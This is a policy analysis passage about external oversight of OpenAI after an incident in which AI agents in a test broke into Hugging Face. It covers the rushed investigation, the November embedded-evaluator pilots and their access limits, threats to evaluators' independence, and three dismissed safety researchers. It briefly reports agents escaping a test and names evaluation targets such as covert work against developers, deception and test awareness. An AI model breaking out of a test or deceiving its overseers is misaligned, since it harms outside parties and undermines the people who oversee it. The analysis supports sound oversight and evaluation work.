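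Six days was too short for a full investigation. If the three investigators had divided the roughly 1,300 extremely long transcripts and worked ten hours a day, they would have had about eight minutes for each. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though these agents were often unreliable. According to Jackson and Ford, one of the models the investigators used had taken part in the incident, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". The investigators also had no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents.

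OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warning signs in May. OpenAI also excluded its own investigation process. The visitors therefore learned a lot about how the agents behaved, but they could not examine why OpenAI's staff had let the test continue, which matters at least as much for preventing another incident.

### The November pilots

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access like that of employees. Apollo Research argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders usually test the final version of a model shortly before release, but some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Another problem is that models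 may realise they are being tested.

Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. This is clearly right, because the main model involved was never due for release. But an embedded evaluator might not have caught it either, since OpenAI's own responders had inside access and still let the test continue. An evaluator with no deadline to meet might have objected, but somebody at OpenAI would have had to listen. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on decisions.

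On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations. The table draws on the evaluators' announcements and on passages from OpenAI's announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
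| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), then its monitoring | Two assessments, the second agreed provisionally |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, one public report |

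Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, details the conditions of its work with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can review selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

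OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Transluce can appeal disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce may tell readers if these removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the committee will receive the complete findings. This restriction matters a good deal after July because if Transluce found that an internal prototype behaved like the one that broke into Hugging Face, the committee would find out but the public wouldn't.

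Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticises the whole programme on similar grounds in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

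The missing messages may be a serious gap, because before the Hugging Face break-in nobody at OpenAI put together what different teams had seen. An outsider who could read several teams' messages might make that kind of connection, but one who sees only selected tests and transcripts probably would not.

Apollo's evaluators can talk freely to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, though NPR reports that they can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish information from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor often fails at weekends, Apollo could use the remark to decide what to test, even if it couldn't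 publish the remark.

These pilots involve little contact with customers. OpenAI says that the first assessments focus on training and internal use, and the resources it lists include source code, training data and monitoring systems but not customers' conversations. The pilots are closer to placements in incident response than to customer work, so an evaluator may learn how an agent escapes from a test without learning how a hospital clerk uses a chatbot.

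Transluce's pilot could provide some evidence about foresight with little extra work, because Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027. Before it begins, the people who worked at OpenAI could each list the failures they expect its tests to miss. Colleagues who had only read the pilot's findings could do the same, and the second assessment would show whose lists were better. The evidence would be weak because so few people would take part, and those chosen for the pilot may already have been better evaluators.

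### What the access costs

Apollo is committing six researchers to its pilot for four months. Charnock and colleagues expect the burden to be heavier for evaluators than for AI companies, because few organisations are qualified and those that are may have to take staff away from research or from testing models before release. The companies also have to vet visitors, set up equipment and answer questions. METR's three weeks at Anthropic suggest that even a short visit by one person can be worth this effort, but evaluators may find less on later visits if the first visitor caught the easiest faults.

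Companies also risk exposing secrets. An evaluator might overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, or an employee might confide something that managers don't know. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, escorts, and workspaces away from unrelated projects. These measures would protect secrets, but they would also reduce the chance discoveries that are part of the reason for working on site. A company would do better to control what information evaluators take away than whom they meet.

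A company may also fear that an evaluator's notes will end up in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. If embedded assessment stays voluntary, only the companies that admit evaluators take on this legal risk.

An outside investigator's independence is harder to protect than a company's secrets. METR took no payment for its work on the Hugging Face incident, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also admits that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. METR says these concerns affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but it stands by its conclusions. This admission makes METR easier to trust, but readers can't tell which parts of the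 report would otherwise have been more critical.

Other arrangements give a company more direct control. METR (2026) disclosed that it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. This arrangement may be a good way to find faults, because someone who reports to the engineers can help fix them, but it is a poor way to reassure the public.

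Other industries have rules to stop inspectors from becoming too friendly with the people they inspect. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job with a bank they supervised, so they have less reason to go easy on a future employer. The US nuclear regulator has long limited how many years an inspector can be stationed at the same power plant.

The drawback of such a limit is that inspectors take their knowledge of the site with them when they leave. Scientists on loan to the National Science Foundation helped their colleagues more after longer stays, and evaluators probably also need time to understand a company's systems. The current pilots last weeks or months, so for now evaluators are more likely to leave too early than to stay too long. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment. An evaluation organisation could provide this while replacing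 its people every year or two, with enough overlap for each to teach the next. But METR's difficulty would remain, because the organisation itself would still need to be invited back.

### Three dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who feel able to talk to them. In October 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It calls this a breach of trust and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

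The three dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the dismissal was because of how Korbak had communicated with METR, but said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable and, according to a letter from the three, had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

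OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes they mishandled, so outsiders can't judge who is right. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Even if talking to METR was Korbak's job, Korbak could have broken a rule about how to do it. The rules may also have been unclear, or OpenAI may have applied them unfairly.

In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the fired researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes them as saying that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". The researchers had just lost their jobs, so they are not neutral witnesses, but they were well placed to hear from colleagues. The letter can't show how widespread the fear is. Nor would a count of safety complaints, which could fall because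 employees had fewer worries or because they had stopped mentioning them.

The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI was justified. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong may avoid conversations that the rules allow, especially with outsiders. The people who carry knowledge between groups are the most exposed, because sharing information is their job. Apollo's approved list may add to the problem, since an employee who isn't on it can't discuss anything substantive with the evaluators without OpenAI finding out. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by giving staff worked examples of what they may and may not tell an evaluator, and by telling them whom to ask when unsure. It could do this without revealing anything about the three cases.
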